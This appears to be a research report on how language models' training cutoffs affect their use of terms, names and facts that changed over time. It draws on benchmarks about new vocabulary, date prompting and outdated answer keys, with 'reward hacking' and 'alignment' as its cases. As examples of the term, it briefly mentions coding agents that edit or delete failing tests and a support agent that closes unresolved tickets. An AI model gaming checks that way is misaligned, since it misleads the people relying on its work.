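In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimated training cutoffs from the models' answers alone. They had a language model draw about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713, roughly seven for each week, whose answers would have been hard to predict. The same language model scored the tested models' answers from 0 to 2 against reference answers. The researchers used an algorithm to search for dates at which a model's scores dropped abruptly. They also recorded any cutoff given by the developer or by the model itself.

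| Model | Stated by the developer | Reported by the model | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

For GPT-4o, the stated cutoff, the date when its scores drop, and the cutoff the model itself reports all agree. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, they span almost three years. Its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 after September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. When asked, the model gave a cutoff two years before that drop, so a model's answer about its own cutoff can be badly misleading.

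Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 and then to 0.05. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic first trained the model on text up to early 2023 and later added a smaller amount of newer text. This is possible, but more than a dozen models in the study, from nine companies, show a drop in the same month. It seems unlikely that so many companies stopped collecting most of their text at once. The cause may be the questions, or something that changed on the web in early 2023.

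After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions, while GPT-OSS-120B declined 32% and mostly guessed. Neither declining nor guessing would help much with terminology, because "What is reward hacking?" looks the same whether or not the meaning has changed since the model was trained, whereas a question about an event in 2025 contains a clue that it may be too recent.

Models can also give outdated answers about changes that happened well before their cutoffs. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models who led governments, coached teams, chaired organisations and owned companies in particular years. Llama 2, a Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022, gave Toshiba as the owner of the computer company Dynabook in 2020, when Sharp owned it. A model trained after the AI Safety Institute was renamed in February 2025 could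 likewise still use the old name.

### How well do models know new words?

The best recent evidence on vocabulary comes from a study of Korean, *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026). It collected 4,271 Korean words and phrases, estimated the year each first appeared, and tested 21 models with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026. Each model's results were split between words that appeared before its cutoff and words that appeared after. In one task, the model defined a word, given either alone or with one example sentence. A judge model marked each definition as exact, partial or wrong, and the table shows the average percentage marked exact.

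| Models | What the model saw | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 proprietary models | Word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| 13 proprietary models | Word and one sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| 8 open-weight models | Word alone | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| 8 open-weight models | Word and one sentence | 31.4% | 15.3% |

The 11.1% could occur even if companies' stated cutoffs are correct. Models can work out some new words from their parts. Some words were in use before the earliest example Kim and colleagues found, so a word they dated after a model's cutoff may be older.

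In a year-by-year comparison of five of the models, each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from the year of its own cutoff, however good its Korean was in general. Part of this shortfall arises simply because a model whose training text ends in September has no examples of a word coined in November. But all five models' scores were already falling for words from the years before their cutoffs, which fits the idea that models learn a word only after people have used it for some time.

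A single example sentence added about 20 percentage points to the proprietary models' scores on words newer than their training cutoffs, although they still failed to define two-thirds of those words exactly. The same group scored 83.3% when they only had to choose the right word for a gap in a sentence, but this is weaker evidence of understanding because models did almost as well on words they couldn't define.

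*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 Korean slang words that had appeared in the news since 2020. Average scores on most tasks were only about 30 to 50 out of 100, even though most of the models came out after most of the words did. Lee and colleagues concluded that training cutoffs couldn't fully explain the low scores and suggested that the models also struggled because the words were rare. "Alignment" isn't rare in writing about AI, so models may pick up its newer uses faster than they learn Korean slang.

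### What happens when an old word gains a new sense?

Kim and colleagues left out old words with new senses because dating a new sense is much harder than finding the first appearance of a new word. This is a serious gap for this report, since the use of both "alignment" and "reward hacking" changed while the terms stayed the same.

NEO-BENCH, a 2024 test of language models on new English vocabulary by Zheng and colleagues, included some existing words with new meanings, such as "ice" in a sense related to cars. Models tended to define and translate these words literally. Of the three types of new vocabulary in the study, models defined and translated this type correctly least often.

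Yet repurposed words were the easiest type by another measure. Zheng and colleagues filled a gap in each passage with either the new term or one of 5,000 common words, then ranked the results by perplexity. Repurposed words ranked 266 places better on average than other new terms. The models also did well when they chose repurposed words from a list to complete a passage. The models had seen these words many times and could often place them correctly, but when they had to explain one, they gave its familiar meaning.

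Testing whether models recognise the term "reward hacking" would reveal little about which sense they have learned, because a model that lacks the newer sense can still explain the older one fluently and correctly. With a new word like "doomscrolling", a model that hasn't learned the meaning may give a visibly wrong answer.

In *KoAGE*, Kim and colleagues asked models how Korean words were formed, for example by blending or abbreviation, first without and then with the correct definition. The definition raised the proprietary models' scores by 10.8 percentage points for words from after their cutoffs but by only 3.3 points for earlier words. The researchers think that models keep using the analysis they already have of a familiar word. If the same is true of meanings, a sentence illustrating the newer sense of "reward hacking" may help less than one illustrating an entirely new word. But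 the result may not carry over, because analysing how a word is formed is a different task from choosing between its senses.

### Predictions for the three terms

The following predictions are inferences from this evidence, and nobody appears to have tested them.

When models write about AI safety, they should differ most clearly in the names they use for organisations. Models with cutoffs before 14 February 2025, when the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, should use the old name. Models with cutoffs in the following months will probably use both names, and those with cutoffs in 2026 should mostly use the new one. The change should take longer for bodies that few people write about, such as the American consortium that dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. Even Claude Fable 5 is out of date on the American center. Its training text ends in January 2026, when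 the center was called CAISI, so it would need a search to find the name CAISSI.

Models' use of the phrase "AI security" should change more slowly than their use of the names. Most models will probably define it as protecting AI systems from attackers, which is still correct. Models with later cutoffs should be more likely to add that it can also mean protecting people from those who misuse AI. They will probably keep calling the field "AI safety", since people still do.

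The wider sense of "reward hacking", which includes coding agents that cheat on tests, became common in 2025. A model like GPT-5, whose knowledge ends in September 2024, should therefore usually describe reward hacking as something that happens in training. Its definition may be nearly identical to that of a model with a 2026 cutoff, because both senses involve getting a high score in an unintended way. Their examples should differ more. The older model should be more likely to mention the boat that spins in circles, and the newer one a coding agent that edits its tests. Taking the word "reward" literally also favours the older sense.

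**Alignment.** Models with different cutoffs probably differ little in how they use this word. OpenAI and Anthropic were already using it for the behaviour of assistants by early 2022, so even Claude Opus 3, with a cutoff of August 2023, had more than a year of such text to learn from. The wording of the question probably matters more than the cutoff. "What is AI alignment?" calls for an answer about goals and human values, "Is this chatbot well aligned?" calls for one about behaviour, and "What is alignment?" may produce an explanation of wheels or margins. Later models might use the word for assistants' behaviour more often when they write freely, but this is little more than a guess, because nobody has counted how common each sense is in training data.

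The prediction about names is the most reliable, because the dates are known and a model can't learn a name before it exists. Small differences in how models use "alignment" could easily be due to chance, so that prediction would be the hardest to disprove.

### How could researchers test this?

Researchers could put the same questions to several models and vary only the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues did this with facts. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to estimate from a model's internal activity whether the fact it was recalling had since changed. They then questioned two models, one trained before a change and one trained after it. Across twelve pairs of models, the probe scored the earlier model higher between 97.5% and 99.8% of the time. The wording of the questions couldn't explain the difference, because both models received the same ones.

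Elbadry and colleagues also found that methods relying on a model's uncertainty did little better than guessing at detecting outdated facts, because the models recalled old answers as confidently as current ones. If terminology works the same way, researchers have to examine what the models write to find outdated usage, rather than look for hesitant answers.

One question per term isn't enough, since a model may be able to recognise a sense that it wouldn't offer on its own. Four tasks would give a fuller picture:

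| Task | Example for "reward hacking" | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Bare definition | "What is reward hacking? Give one example." | Whether the example involves training or an agent at work |
| Term in context | "What does 'reward-hacked' mean in this sentence: The support agent reward-hacked by closing tickets it had not resolved?" | Whether the model explains the cheating without assuming that somebody was training the agent |
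| Free writing | "Write a paragraph about a coding agent that deletes failing tests so that its work looks finished." | Whether the model uses the term without being given it |
| Dated passage | "What does 'reward hacking' mean in this passage from 2016?" | Whether the model reads a later sense into the passage |

Asking a model to define a term without context shows which sense it uses by default. Researchers should ask many times, since a model's answers vary, and should leave out any date, which might change the sense it uses. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), by contrast, includes a date in its question about what "deepfake" meant in 2018. Researchers could then automatically sort the definitions by whether each is closer in meaning to a description of the older or newer sense, much as *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) does for other words. That would work better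 for "AI security" than for "reward hacking", whose two senses are very similar.

The task with a sentence has a different weakness. The context in the support agent sentence nearly gives away the term's meaning, so a model could answer well without having learned anything about the term. Researchers could check this by replacing the term with an invented word. If a model explains "The support agent *florped* by closing tickets it had not resolved" equally well, the context was enough to produce the answer.

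Free writing shows which term a model uses. A model might process the wider sense of "reward hacking" correctly and still write "cheating" or "specification gaming". Any of these terms would be acceptable, but a steady change from earlier to later models would be evidence of drift.

The dated passage is the only task where a later cutoff could be a disadvantage. A model that always gives the newest sense might do well on the other three tasks but misread a text from 2016. There is some evidence that models make this kind of mistake. *HALTT* (2026), a study of how hateful vocabulary has changed, cites earlier work in which models tended to treat once-neutral words that are purely offensive today as if they had always been derogatory.

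*Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar bias towards the present when a model tried to reconstruct parts of the 1911 edition of Roget's Thesaurus. The model produced none of the words the edition marked as obsolete. The words it missed are also rarer today than the ones it recovered, by a factor of about 1.6 at the median. That difference is modest, and failing to produce an old word is not the same as misreading it.

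The test also needs controls, because later models tend to be better at most things. "Gradient descent", a standard method of training models, and "overfitting", which means learning the training examples too closely, have kept their meanings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an earlier model gives the current sense of the drifted terms in 30% of its answers and a later model does so in 70%. On the stable terms, their rates of correct answers are 85% and 95%. The later model gained 40 points on the drifted terms and 10 on the stable ones, so about 30 points are left for drift to explain:

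(70 − 30) − (95 − 85) = 30

This subtraction is fair only if the stable terms leave as much room for improvement as the drifted ones. If the earlier model already scored 99% on the stable terms, the later one could hardly do better on them, and general improvement on the drifted terms would look like an effect of drift. The stable terms should therefore be about as rare and difficult as the drifted ones.

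Renamings are another way to check the scoring. Models with cutoffs in 2023 and 2024 both predate the British institute's new name, so neither should use it. If the later model still seems more current, the scores probably reflect something else, such as longer answers that happen to mention both senses.

Three terms are also too few to show how models handle shifts in meaning in general. Asking each question a thousand times would only show more precisely how a model uses those three. A larger test could add "policy", whose meaning shifted towards governance in OpenAI's writing, and "superintelligence", which American agencies now have to use for ordinary AI.

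### Is it the cutoff or the model?

The hardest problem in comparing models with different cutoffs is that a company releasing a model with newer training text has usually also changed the model's size, its mix of sources and how it learns to answer questions. Zheng and colleagues found that models with later cutoffs handled new words better, but noted that those models also benefited from better algorithms and more resources.

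Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because they often score the same text differently. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), Boustanifar and Mansouri gave models from seven companies the same 1,946 transcripts of calls between large American firms and financial analysts. The models rated qualities such as uncertainty and integrity, using identical definitions and scales. The correlation between two models' rankings of the transcripts averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. About a third of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on. Another third came from some models consistently scoring higher than others, and the rest from individual models scoring particular transcripts unusually high or low.

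The average correlation between the models' answers fell to 0.23 when Boustanifar and Mansouri gave them an explicit rule, which was to count specific words, such as names and dates, and divide by the length of the text. If models' answers differ this much when the text and definition are the same, a difference between how an older GPT model and a newer Claude model use "alignment" could easily have nothing to do with their cutoffs.

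Comparing only models from one company's family removes some of these differences, but the *KoAGE* results show that many remain. The table gives the percentage of pre-cutoff words that each model defined exactly when given only the word.

| Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (September 2024) | 51.2% | GPT-5.4 mini (August 2025) | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (January 2025) | 64.9% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (March 2026) | 32.9% |
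| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B (August 2024) | 22.5% | EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | 1.2% |

In the first two pairs, the later model is a smaller or cheaper version, which probably explains most of the drop. The third pair are EXAONE models from the Korean company LG, and the later one is about four times as large. (Their dates are release months, because LG didn't publish the cutoffs.) Its lower score may only mean that it declined to answer more often, since Kim and colleagues counted "I don't know" as wrong. The pairs also aren't perfectly matched, because a later cutoff adds newer and harder words to the list. Still, someone who compared only these models might conclude that newer training text makes models worse at vocabulary.

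A better comparison would use models of similar size, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a cutoff of February 2026. They scored 51.2% and 57.5% on the same measure. But OpenAI may have changed much more than the training text between them, and outsiders can't find out what. Companies also withdraw old models, so researchers who want to repeat a test later would need models with public weights.

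### Training models on separate periods

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by training the models themselves. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) divided books published between 1750 and 1940 into five periods. They trained a separate small model from scratch on 10 million tokens from each period, using the same method for all five. They trained each model three times from different random starting points, which showed how much results varied by chance.

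The comparison models were versions of Llama 3, a modern model with 8 billion parameters, trained further on each period's books. They are more fluent, but the further training took nearly twice as long as training a small model from scratch, and they retain modern knowledge.

To see whether the models had learned senses from the future, the researchers took example sentences from the Oxford English Dictionary, which records when each sense of a word first appeared. They removed the word and asked the model to complete the sentence. For example, "I tried to call the operator but the phone was ___" needs a sense of "dead" first recorded in 1882. They counted a sentence as completed if the right word was among the model's 100 most likely answers, and then calculated:

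normalised leakage = (share of later senses completed) / (share of earlier senses completed)

Dividing by the completion rate for the earlier senses corrects for general capability, since a more capable model will complete more sentences of every kind. A model that completed 20% of the sentences using the later senses and 40% of those using the earlier ones would score 0.5.

The adapted Llama models leaked much more than the models trained from scratch, even after this correction. The version adapted to books from 1750–1820 gave "pound" as its top answer for a sentence about cars, which didn't exist yet. The model trained from scratch on the same books gave the word a very low probability. It did give "silver" a reasonable probability in a sentence about medals, but that sentence also mentioned gold, so the model could have predicted "silver" without having learned the later sense.

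Perplexity was also more informative for Fittschen and colleagues than for Zheng and colleagues. In a sentence about a conversation "in the station at fort wayne", the word "station" was hard to predict for the earliest model but easier for models trained on text from the railway age. The changing content of the books is the most likely explanation, because the training method and the amount of text were the same for every model.

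The same design could work for AI safety terms. Researchers could train a series of otherwise identical models, each on text from a single year, such as 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, and give them the same test. This would show how each year's writers used the terms. To imitate commercial models more closely, they could train a second series on all text up to the end of each year, keeping the total amount of text equal. Comparing the two series would show how much older text keeps a model using earlier meanings.

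Such small models would have limitations. On a grammar test, the models trained from scratch scored between 0.70 and 0.74, while the adapted Llama models scored up to 0.84. A term that occurs once per million tokens would appear only about ten times in a training set of 10 million, which is probably too few for a model to learn one sense of "reward hacking", let alone two. Researchers would need much more text or text focused on AI. They would also have to train every model to answer questions using the same examples, and leave the tested terms out of those examples so that the models couldn't learn the newer senses from them.

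## Does telling a model the date change the sense it uses?

Putting a date in a question is far easier than training a model on text from a chosen period. When a fact has changed, including a date often makes a model switch from the old answer to the new one. There is less evidence about words that have changed meaning, and most of it concerns the reverse, asking a model to answer as if it were an earlier year.

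### Vietnam's new provinces

On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its districts and merged most of its communes and urban wards. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 language models on the reform. The reform is a convenient test because it took effect on a known day and official tables give the correct province for every address.

In one question, Phan and Nguyen ask which province Hòa Hiệp commune is in, giving its old address in Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province. Since the reform, the answer has been Ho Chi Minh City. They asked such questions in three versions: one with no date, one beginning "As of" and a post-reform month, and one beginning "After the 2025 reorganization".

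A model counted as knowing the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the affected addresses when the question named the reform. At least 20 of the 67 models passed, and three others returned too many empty answers to count. When the question had no date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the addresses. Adding a date made most of them give it much more often, and six gave it every time.

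Phan and Nguyen call this tendency the temporal default. The model can give both answers, but gives the old one unless something in the question indicates the time period. A tester who asked only undated questions would think that most of these models had no information about the reform, while one who always named the reform would overestimate how often ordinary users get the new answer.

The questions contained the name of the old province, so the models might have copied it. But when Phan and Nguyen left the name out, the default became more common, and 19 of the 20 models gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the addresses.

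A better objection is that an old address prompts an old answer, because someone who mentions an abolished district may want to know which province it used to belong to. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards by their post-reform names, without a district. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the 120 names that had also existed before the reform, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for 49%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first at least 85% of the time, so the old address probably explains most of their tendency to give the old province. Like GPT-6, these two models could also name the successor of all 29 provinces that had been merged into one with a different name, even without being given a date, and had trouble only when they had to apply the change to an address.

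Counting only answers that give the new province alone makes some models look worse than a user would find them. Fable 5.1 gave only the new province for 2% of the undated questions, but it mentioned the new province in 86% of its answers, usually after the old one.

Naming the reform helped even more than giving a date, but it can also reveal the answer. MiniMax-M3 did not meet Phan and Nguyen's standard for knowing the reform, yet its score rose from 0% to 43% when the question named the reform, probably because the model guessed a plausible merger. With only a date, its score stayed below 10%. A date can also make a model report changes that never happened. When given one, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 began to place wards in a neighbouring province even though the wards' own province had kept its name, and their accuracy on those wards fell by about 20 percentage points.

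### Does it matter where the date appears?

Companies often put today's date in a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. Phan and Nguyen compared this with putting a date in the question itself, and ran some models both with and without reasoning. The table shows the percentage of answers that gave only the old province.

| Date | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
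|---|---|---|
| "Today is ..." in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 29–78% for four models |
| "As of ..." in the question | 1–86% for eight models | 0% for seven of eight models |

Two Claude models did better than the table suggests when they reasoned with the date in the system prompt. Fable 5.1 usually put the new province first, and Opus 5.5 nearly always named both provinces.

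The two rows differ in wording as well as position, so Phan and Nguyen also swapped the phrases. When they moved "Today is ..." into the question, the share of old answers fell for six of eight models, by 14 to 76 percentage points. Putting "As of ..." in the system prompt lowered the share for only three. Position therefore seems to matter more than wording. They suggest that the model may treat a date in the system prompt as the current date, and a date in the question as a limit on what the user is asking. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

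Phan and Nguyen gave models a tool for looking up the date, but it hardly helped. Five of six models without reasoning never used it. Even when the researchers supplied the tool's result themselves, 69–99% of answers still gave only the old province.

Reasoning doesn't remove the default either. When given no date, Claude Sonnet 5.5 named only the new province for 51% of addresses without reasoning and 9% with it, largely because more of its answers named both provinces. Reasoning did help Claude Haiku 5.5 use a date, raising its score on dated questions from 20% to 94%.

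Phan and Nguyen designed these comparisons after seeing their main results, and ran each one once, mostly on 80 addresses. When they repeated some earlier tests, overall rates varied by up to 10 points. Moving the date from the system prompt to the question improved GPT-6's result by 74 points, which is too large to dismiss as chance. Tencent's HY4 improved by 8 points, which could be chance.

A supposedly undated question may also contain a date that the tester never sees. The standard format for Meta's Muse-Glimmer inserts today's date, and in that format the model named only the new province in answer to 55% of undated questions. When Phan and Nguyen removed the inserted date, the figure fell to 9%. Anyone comparing how models define "reward hacking" would have to check for inserted dates too.

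### Why does the old answer win?

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of four fairly small base models with public weights. Base models have not had the further training that produces a chatbot.

The researchers used Wikidata, a public database, to collect 8,746 cases in which one person succeeded another in a post such as head of state, chief executive or head coach. They compared the probabilities each model gave the two names, first after a plain question and then after one that began with "As of" and a date in the successor's term. They recorded a conflict if the predecessor's name was more probable after the plain question and the successor's was more probable after the dated one. To make sure the model could recall the successor, they dropped cases where it gave the successor's name an average probability of less than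 about 5% per token even with the date.

Conflicts made up 4.1% of the remaining cases for the smallest model and 10.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures measure something different from the higher Vietnamese ones. Hossain and colleagues counted conflicts across thousands of unrelated changes, while Phan and Nguyen studied one reform and reported how often the models that knew about it failed to apply it.

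The facts that produced conflicts also differed between models. Of the 1,287 cases that produced a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four. A list of one model's outdated answers would therefore be a poor guide to another's.

With a short date before the plain question, the successor ranked first in 61–81% of conflicts, compared with only 15–42% with an instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the date, because Hossain and colleagues selected these cases by checking that a date worked. Chatbots may also respond better to ordinary words than base models do. In the Vietnamese study, "currently" worked about as well as a date for three Claude models when the question did not include the old province.

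To find out where the preference arises, Hossain and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on the dated question and saved its internal state at the last token. Then they ran it on the plain question and replaced its state with the saved one at a single layer (one of the 28 or 32 processing steps in these models). At the most effective layer, this changed which name the model preferred in 72–85% of conflicts. The effective layers were all in the later part of the model. This makes the result less surprising, because the next word is almost fixed by the time the model reaches its last few layers, so copying the state there comes close to copying the answer.

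They also tried a gentler intervention. They averaged the difference between the dated and undated states to get a direction, Δ, and pushed the undated state along it:

h′ = h + αΔ

In this equation, h is the original state and α sets the size of the push. The push made the model prefer the successor in 29–62% of conflicts, compared with 18–31% for a push of equal size in a random direction. For the two Qwen models, the first push worked at least twice as often as the random one. For Mistral and Llama, it worked only 5 and 7 percentage points more often. This is good evidence that a particular direction affects the preference in the Qwen models, but fairly weak evidence for Mistral and Llama.

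These results support the idea that the model has the newer fact but ranks it below the older one. They don't explain why. The obvious explanation is that the older fact appears more often in training text, partly because effective cutoffs lag behind stated ones. Hossain and colleagues could test this only indirectly, by comparing different models, and Phan and Nguyen did not measure training data.

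### Asking a model to forget newer meanings

Telling a model an earlier date can also make it use older information. With no date, Claude Opus 5.5 gave only the old province for 6% of the addresses that included it. When the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025, before the reform, it did so for at least 80%.

Researchers have tried to use this to keep hindsight out of experiments. If someone asks a model to predict share prices for a year already in its training text, it may simply remember them. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tested whether an instruction to ignore everything after a certain date would solve the problem. The researchers tried two such instructions on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, with three kinds of question:

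- On 675 questions about facts, such as who was president in a given year, the instruction worked about 82.5% of the time.
- On 303 words that were new or had changed meaning, it worked about 70% of the time. For example, a model with a cutoff around 2010 should explain "TikTok" as the sound of a clock.
- On 689 questions about the consequences of later events, it worked only about 19.2% of the time. A model that knows nothing after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics to take place in 2020, because it has no reason to foresee the pandemic.

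Reasoning models did far better on the third kind of question, at 48–72%, but not consistently better on words. OpenAI's o3 scored 57–62% on words, below GPT-4o's 69–75%.

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* tested the same words on other models. A plain cutoff instruction worked for 68.5% of the words with Llama 3.3 70B, 66.8% with GPT-4o and 66.6% with gpt-oss-120b. The researchers then tried six prompts with added instructions. Some told the model to reason step by step, and others to state its cutoff or recall relevant dated facts before answering. The best prompt for each model raised its success rate by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, or about 5 to 13 of the 303 words. Stating the cutoff and then recalling facts helped much more with the consequences of later events, raising Llama's rate of correct answers from 39.0% to 58.6%.

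### What counts as success?

Both studies automatically turned each definition into a vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is higher for closer meanings. For a model's answer *o*, the studies calculated how far it leaned towards the older definition:

old share = cos(*o*, old) / [cos(*o*, old) + cos(*o*, new)]

They counted a success if the old share was higher with the cutoff instruction than without it. In this invented example, the instruction succeeds:

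| Answer | Similarity to the old definition | Similarity to the new definition | Old share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a cutoff | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| With a cutoff | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The second answer is still three times as similar to the new definition as to the old one. The criterion counts any movement towards the older sense, even if the model never uses that sense.

Small changes in wording can also move an answer in the right direction by luck. Suppose a model returned to the old sense for a third of the words, and its other answers were equally likely to move either way. Half of those other answers would count as successes, so the score would be 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3, which is about what the studies found. The true rate could be higher than a third, but the published scores don't show whether it is.

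The instruction can fail completely, as it did with the expression "flash mob". *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* quotes answers that a model gave when told to use a cutoff of the end of 2002, before the expression was in dictionaries. Under every prompt shown in full, the model defined a flash mob as a group of people who suddenly gather in public, do something odd and disperse. One answer mentioned the first well-known flash mob, in 2003, and then gave the modern definition.

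"Flash mob" is also an awkward test item because its reference answer for 2002 is that the word has no clear definition in the dictionary. That statement is hard to compare with a definition, so the score for such items may depend as much on phrasing as on how well the model ignores later usage.

### Writing as if from another century

*Chronologic*, a test by Underwood and colleagues, has 866 questions covering the years 1831 to 1930. Each question comes with a description of a source, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897, and the model has to answer as that source might have.

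Recent models did very well on questions of knowledge and inference. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2% and GPT-6 Astra 96.1%, while an August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 65.0%. This category includes 62 questions that nobody could have answered at the time. One asks about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, from the perspective of a 1924 radio handbook. These antennas did not exist until the 1940s, so the right response is "insufficient information". Gemini made only about four mistakes in the category's 234 questions, so it must have recognised nearly all of the unanswerable ones. The prompt stated that "insufficient information" was an available response, which makes the task easier.

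Models did worse at writing passages or dialogue that suited a particular source. GPT-5.6 had the best score, 71.7, and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4. Underwood and colleagues set the scale so that a genuine passage averages 90, so the gap between the models' writing and genuine passages is smaller than it first appears. They still describe the output as recognisable pastiche.

They also checked whether models use the description of the source. When they shuffled the descriptions so that GPT-5.4 received each question with the wrong one, its scores fell by 6 to 14 points. The largest drop, from 68.0 to 54.3, was in writing passages. This shows that the model used the descriptions, although it could still earn much of its score without the right one.

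The sources differ in more than their dates. One question is about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the expected answer is that of an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, who held that Indians themselves had led the way. A colonial commission of 1882 gave Macaulay much more credit, so a model that copied its view would be wrong. A date alone may therefore not be enough to determine whose usage a model should adopt.

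### Is it better to train only on old text?

Training a model only on old text seems the surest way to keep later knowledge out, and *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) gave this idea some support. GPT-4o was asked to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. Even when it was given the date and up to 20 examples, a program that estimates dates from style mostly placed its prose in the twenty-first century. GPT-1914, a much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, came very close to the style of the real texts.

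When the researchers asked models questions as if it were 1914, up to 20% of the answers contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". This wording keeps to the 1914 date but also reveals the model's later knowledge. The researchers tentatively concluded that convincing simulation might require training on text from the period.

Results from newer models have weakened that conclusion. Underwood and colleagues compared these models with Talkie 1930, whose training text stops before 1931. The table shows how the models scored when they wrote their own answers.

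| Model | Filling gaps in a text | Writing passages and dialogue | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930, tuned to follow instructions | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |

Talkie has 13 billion parameters and seems to follow complicated instructions poorly, so its low scores are not good evidence against training on old text. It did much better when it didn't have to write anything. Underwood and colleagues compared the probabilities that several models with public weights assigned to the genuine answers and to wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie's base version ranked first, choosing the genuine answer for 39.5% of the gap-filling questions, compared with 18.2% for Talkie Web, a modern counterpart of the same size.

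A large modern model can often write one answer that suits 1884, but a model trained on old text gives better estimates of which expressions were likely at the time. Those estimates are closer to what a historian of usage wants to know.

### Does this apply to the three AI safety terms?

None of these studies tested technical terms whose meanings changed within a few years. The Vietnamese study is the closest to the case of the renamed institutes, since both have an official date and one current answer. It shows that a model may know the name "AI Security Institute" and still answer "the AI Safety Institute" when a question gives no date.

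If models default to old names because those names appear more often in training text, the effect should be weaker for Britain's institute than for Vietnam's provinces. The institute had its first name for only 15 months, while Vietnam's old map had been in use for years. Some models with cutoffs in 2026 may have been trained on more uses of the institute's new name than its old one, and could use the new name by default.

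A date helps less when a term has two current senses. Adding "as of 2026" to a question about "reward hacking" rules out neither sense, because people still use the term both for faults in training and for agents that cheat at run time. "As of 2016" helps more, because the use for coding agents came later. For "alignment", even an exact year may not be enough. In 2015 Yudkowsky used the word for a field of research, while Soares and Fallenstein had just used it for a property of a system. As in the question about Macaulay, a model would need to know whose usage to follow.

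Models may also find it harder to ignore changes that came just after the date they are given than changes that came years later. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* tested this by asking Llama 3.3 70B whether historical events had occurred, while telling it to ignore everything after a set date. With a plain instruction, the model correctly denied 74.9% of events when the set date was nine years before the event's year, but only 67.3% when it was just before that year. If the same holds for word meanings, a model could more easily use "reward hacking" as people did in 2016 than as they did in 2024. But the gap disappeared with the best prompt, and recognising an event is a different task from choosing a sense.

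"Data mining" is the only technical term that has been tested individually. *The dynamics of meaning through time* (Alrefaie, Salem and colleagues, 2025) asked several older models to describe what it meant in each decade from the 1920s to the 2020s. Experts gave ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Claude Instant the top score of 22 for factual accuracy, and the smallest Llama 2 model 0. The study's only other term was "Michael Jackson", so it is weak evidence about technical vocabulary in general. It also asked for the history directly, and a model that can describe how a term changed may still read the modern sense into an old document, just as GPT-6 could name every province's successor and still give the old province for an address.

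## Do evaluations mark down usage that was correct when the model was trained?

An evaluation can mark down usage that was correct when the model was trained if the answer key is newer than the model's training text. The answer "the AI Safety Institute" is wrong under a key written in 2026, even if that was still the institute's name when the model's training text ended. No published study appears to measure how often this happens. The closest measurements are of the opposite problem, in which answers that are correct today are wrong under an old key.

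### When the key is older than the answer

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) searched five popular sets of factual questions for time-sensitive ones, whose answers can be checked but may change, such as which country has the most people. One answer key from May 2023 gave China, but by 2025 the answer was India. In July 2025 the researchers used an automated web search to find current answers, then compared these with the answer keys and with eight models' answers.

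They defined two measures, both as shares of the time-sensitive questions:

- The drift score is the share for which the key's answer differs from the current one.
- The misleading rate is the share for which a model gives the current answer but the key gives a different one, so the model loses a mark for being right.

| Question set | Released | Time-sensitive share of the set | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model |
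|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2% | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 14% | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10% | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 20% | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11% | 28% | 11–22% |

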